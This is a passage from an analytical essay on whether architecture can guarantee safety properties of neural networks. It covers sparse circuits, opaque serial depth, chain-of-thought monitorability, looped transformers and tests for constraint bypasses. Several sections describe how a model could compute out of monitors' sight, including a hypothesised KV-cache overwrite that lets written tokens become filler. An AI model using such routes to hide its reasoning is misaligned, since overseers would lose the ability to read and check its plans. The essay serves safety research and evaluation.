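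The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text, and an attention head compares the result with the score of an attention sink. The average must shrink as a list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a model's behavior on new inputs is better evidence of understanding the model than finding a small circuit is.

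Weight sparsity is an exact constraint, because a weight of zero carries no information. But it limits only the number of connections, so the remaining values can still encode information in unintended ways. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several components that also did other work. The exact size of some activations also carried information beyond whether they were on or off, and soft concept scores leak information in the same way. Still, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have individual explanations, which isn't true of dense models.

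The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. This could help people study a dense model, but any safety claim about that model would depend on how accurate the translation is, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

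### Why long reasoning should have to appear as text

Many language models write out working steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can read these steps to check what a model intends to do. Part of the argument is that information in an ordinary transformer only moves up through the layers, so the model has to write a token and read it back to use a result from the last layer as input to the first. A task that needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform should therefore force some of the reasoning into text.

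*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit by counting simple operations instead of layers, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read. Operations that can run at the same time count as one round, and each takes at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three rounds: four sums of pairs, then two, then one. A neuron with four inputs takes one round to multiply them by its weights, two to add the products and one to apply its activation function, so its depth is 4.

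Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These are upper limits, because another arrangement of the same calculation might be shallower.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so their figures aren't comparable with those for Gemma 3. For a standard transformer with L layers, d coordinates per token and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

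depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 64 layers, 4,096 coordinates and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 64 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 5,248. Doubling the length of the text adds only 64. Other designs can make the same model far deeper:

| Design | Computation between readable tokens | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | one pass through the layers | about 5,200 |
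| Looped transformer that runs all its layers four times | four passes | about 21,000 |
| Model that feeds its last vector back in as a "thought" 1,000 times | 1,000 passes | about 5.2 million |
| Model that stores unreadable vectors between conversations | any number of passes | no fixed limit |

How far a safety property can rest on architecture depends on which points in the computation people can read. DiffusionGemma writes a passage by revising all its tokens over many steps, and each step passes an intermediate signal to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) that the model is 28.6 times as deep as the matching Gemma 4 model if that signal is unreadable, but only 1.1 times as deep if it is readable.

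Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that developers can apply before training. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them by imitating text or other media that people understand, nobody later adds new symbols or continuous vectors to its outputs, and nobody retrains it to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data. The rule is clear but permissive, because the tokens still count even if later training garbles the text. The depth limit can therefore hold exactly while the text stops making sense, which would be a failure of interpretation like the one in CycleGAN's maps.

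The count can also mislead in the other direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition of depth, because the extra depth comes from long chains of very small calculations.

### How much models compute without writing it down

Depth has grown slowly, and Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that writes a chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000. But a limit on depth doesn't determine how well a model uses the depth it has. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after initial training reason better without written steps. Some changes to the architecture also improve this kind of reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*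 (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. Better training lets a model do more within the same depth limit, so the model doesn't need to bypass the limit to improve.

The question became more pressing in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra was a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers more than once. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that 32 layers run twice are as deep as 64 layers run once, so looping doesn't by itself add depth.

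Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company's current models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, measured how many steps of a calculation models can do without writing them down. Each model received a long series of calculations, such as "b = b - d", in which later steps used earlier results. Each line ended with a placeholder where the model could work out that step, and the model had to answer with only the final number. In an ordinary transformer, a step can use an earlier result only in a layer above the one that computed it, so the number of layers still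 limits how long the chain of steps can be.

Astra got half the answers right on chains about seven times as long as those GPT-4 could handle and four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next best model, could handle. MBaert then found that Astra could guess some results without doing every step. On two new versions of the test that ruled out the most obvious shortcuts, Astra's lead shrank to chains about three times as long as the other models could handle.

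A twofold difference in depth doesn't easily explain a sevenfold difference in performance. Better training probably explains part of it, and so may the remaining shortcuts. MBaert suggests another possibility, which would be a true bypass of the depth limit. Attention reads keys and values that the model has stored for earlier tokens, and a looped model can save memory by reusing that storage:

1. Suppose the model runs its block ten times per token but has storage for only five passes. Pass 6 then overwrites what pass 1 stored.
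2. When the next token makes its first pass, it reads what the previous token stored in its sixth.
3. The chain of unwritten computation therefore grows by five passes with every token. After 1,000 tokens it could be about 5,000 passes long, though no token gets more than ten.

The written tokens could then be filler. There is no public evidence that Astra works this way, and one commenter on MBaert's post said that OpenAI's other statements indicate that it doesn't. But the example shows that a limit per token isn't enough, because the longest path through the whole text also has to be short.

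### An argument against relying on architecture

StyleGAN's droplets, the leak through expert-choice routing and the other bypasses suggest a general argument:

1. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not the designer wanted it.
2. If a constraint removes something useful, any way of getting it back lowers the loss.
3. Designers rarely close every route, and training may use one that they left open.

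A safety property that rests on a constraint could therefore fail, perhaps without anyone noticing.

The claim about training is almost true by definition, but gradient descent doesn't find everything that would lower the loss. For example, ordinary training would probably never have produced a network that computes with rounding errors. Expert-choice models with groups of 2,048 tokens made little use of the leak, although it had plenty of capacity.

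The more a constraint raises the loss, the more strongly training favors ways around it, and a constraint that removes nothing useful creates no such pressure. Information about later tokens lowered the loss by about 10% in the smallest routing groups, which is a very large improvement for a language model. Capping activations at 1,000 raised perplexity by only about 0.6%, so there was much less to gain from getting around the cap.

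Designers also have a reason to remove the depth limit themselves. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. A company that wants those savings can build a different model without waiting for gradient descent to find a way past the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point to Pachocki, that other companies might pursue such designs even if OpenAI goes no further with them. For the claim about chains of thought, a deliberate design change seems a more likely way to lose the constraint than a hidden bypass.

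The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training may use an open route, because it leaves open how often this happens. The published cases can't be used to estimate a rate, since researchers seldom write papers about constraints that hold. Tian examined thirteen published models for a channel through normalization statistics at test time and found that only two had one. This count is useful, but it covers only one kind of route.

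Selection can also make bypasses look rarer than they are. People noticed the droplets because they were visible, the shortcut in contrastive learning because accuracy passed 99.9%, and the routing leak because the loss was implausibly low. A bypass that neither spoils the output nor makes the results suspicious could go unreported for years.

### Harmless bypasses and exact guarantees

Most known bypasses did little harm beyond leaving blemishes in images or making models harder to compress, and researchers eventually removed many of them. This is somewhat reassuring about architecture in general but less so about safety, because nobody relied on instance normalization to keep signal strength secret. A safety property also has to hold while the flaw is still undiscovered, and researchers named attention sinks about six years after the first transformers.

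Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information can help a concept model rely on misleading clues, which may harm fairness and privacy, but rightly treats this as a general weakness of neural networks. Even so, a user who chose a concept bottleneck to prevent it would have been misled.

Exact independence is a much stronger reply to the argument, because some constraints are theorems that no amount of training can break. A correct causal mask is the clearest example:

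1. Each token's initial vector depends only on that token and its position.
2. Attention gives every later token a weight of exactly zero, so a token's attention output depends only on its own vector and those of earlier tokens.
3. RMSNorm and the feed-forward block process each token separately.
4. Therefore, if no vector depends on later tokens before a layer, none does after it, and this continues through any number of layers.

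No step of the proof uses the values of the weights. Step 3 fails for models with expert-choice routing, because their feed-forward blocks compare tokens with one another. The theorem is still true of the models it describes, but it doesn't cover models with this kind of routing.

Even a correct proof can guarantee less than people want. Suppose a lender's model never receives applicants' ethnicity, so changing that entry in the records can't affect its decisions. If the model receives addresses, and 90% of the applicants from one neighbourhood belong to the same ethnic group, it can still treat people from that neighbourhood differently, which has much the same effect as using ethnicity. The architecture guarantees that the model doesn't use the entry, but not that its decisions are unrelated to ethnicity.

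| Safety claim | What the architecture can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model can't see an input | Changing only that input never changes the output | Other inputs don't reveal it |
| Decisions pass through readable concepts | The final predictor receives only the concept scores | Each score means only what its name says |
| Sparse weights make circuits readable | Components with no connection can't affect each other directly | Each remaining connection has one meaning |
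| Long reasoning appears as text | The unwritten part of a computation has a limited depth | The text describes the computation accurately |

The middle column contains statements about functions, which mathematicians can prove. Architecture alone can't settle the statements in the right-hand column, because they are about the data or about what numbers and words mean.

A leaky constraint can still be worth having if it makes unwanted computation harder. Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers made fewer errors after a change of background when they had a concept bottleneck, even a jointly trained one. The depth limit also remains useful even if models learn to do more within it. An ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 passes in a row, compared with the depth of a single pass if it writes nothing. Even if it could do three times as much in a single pass, most of a long calculation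 would still be in the text. A plan with many dependent steps may therefore have to be written out, but the protection is weaker for short calculations, since a simple bad decision might fit easily into one pass.

### Testing a structural claim

The most direct test is to change the forbidden input and check whether the output stays the same. For a causal mask, an engineer can replace every token after the hundredth with a random one and compare the outputs for the first hundred, which should be identical apart from rounding. Changing many inputs together works better because the effect of one distant input through a normalization layer can be too small to notice. Any clear difference shows that the forbidden input affects the output. Since passing the test many times can't rule this out, a proof is still worth having where one is possible.

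Performance better than a constraint should allow can also reveal that a model is getting around it. Pfrommer and colleagues could use this test on normalization because they had a proof that convolutional networks can't locate distant positions without normalization.

MBaert's arithmetic problems need too little depth to test whether a model exceeded its depth limit. Under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, one operation can add or subtract two whole numbers, so a chain of 1,000 such steps needs a depth of only about 1,000, well within the example model's 5,248. Real transformers probably use their depth much less efficiently, so Astra's results are surprising, but they don't show that it exceeded the limit.

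Engineers who suspect that a component carries the information can test this by removing it. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only a circuit and fixing everything else at its average preserved the model's performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it. When looking for a leak, averages are usually a better replacement than zeros because they remove what varies with the input but keep the constant part that later layers depend on. For example, setting the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero broke the model, but setting them to their averages did not. Gao and colleagues warn that fixing components at their averages is still an imperfect check of whether a circuit is the true explanation.

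Engineers can also limit how much information a suspected route can carry, by adding noise or by allowing only a fixed set of symbols. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most 16.6 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds up to 65,536. If the model performs as well with the smaller capacity, it didn't need the rest. If performance drops sharply, either the route mattered or the restriction damaged something else, so it helps to run a control that applies a similar disturbance elsewhere. The smooth noise that Chu and colleagues added to CycleGAN's maps served as such a control.

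A second advantage of discrete symbols is that the model picks each token by sampling, and in normal training no gradient passes back through that choice. Sheffield and colleagues make this a condition for counting text as readable, because a gradient could adjust the symbols in small steps to suit later layers, regardless of what they mean to people. Joint training of concept bottlenecks adjusts the concept scores in this way. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good final answers, can still change how the model uses words, but Sheffield and colleagues expect it to search mostly among texts like those the model already writes.

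The remaining test is to supply what the constraint took away and see whether the bypass disappears. This worked for attention sinks in the experiments with gated attention. The result is harder to interpret if the bypass survives. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave a concept model an extra score for a missing concept, for example, the leak remained. The leak may have served some purpose other than supplying the missing concept, or training may not have favored moving the information from where it was already stored. Penalizing information in the original location would help separate these explanations.
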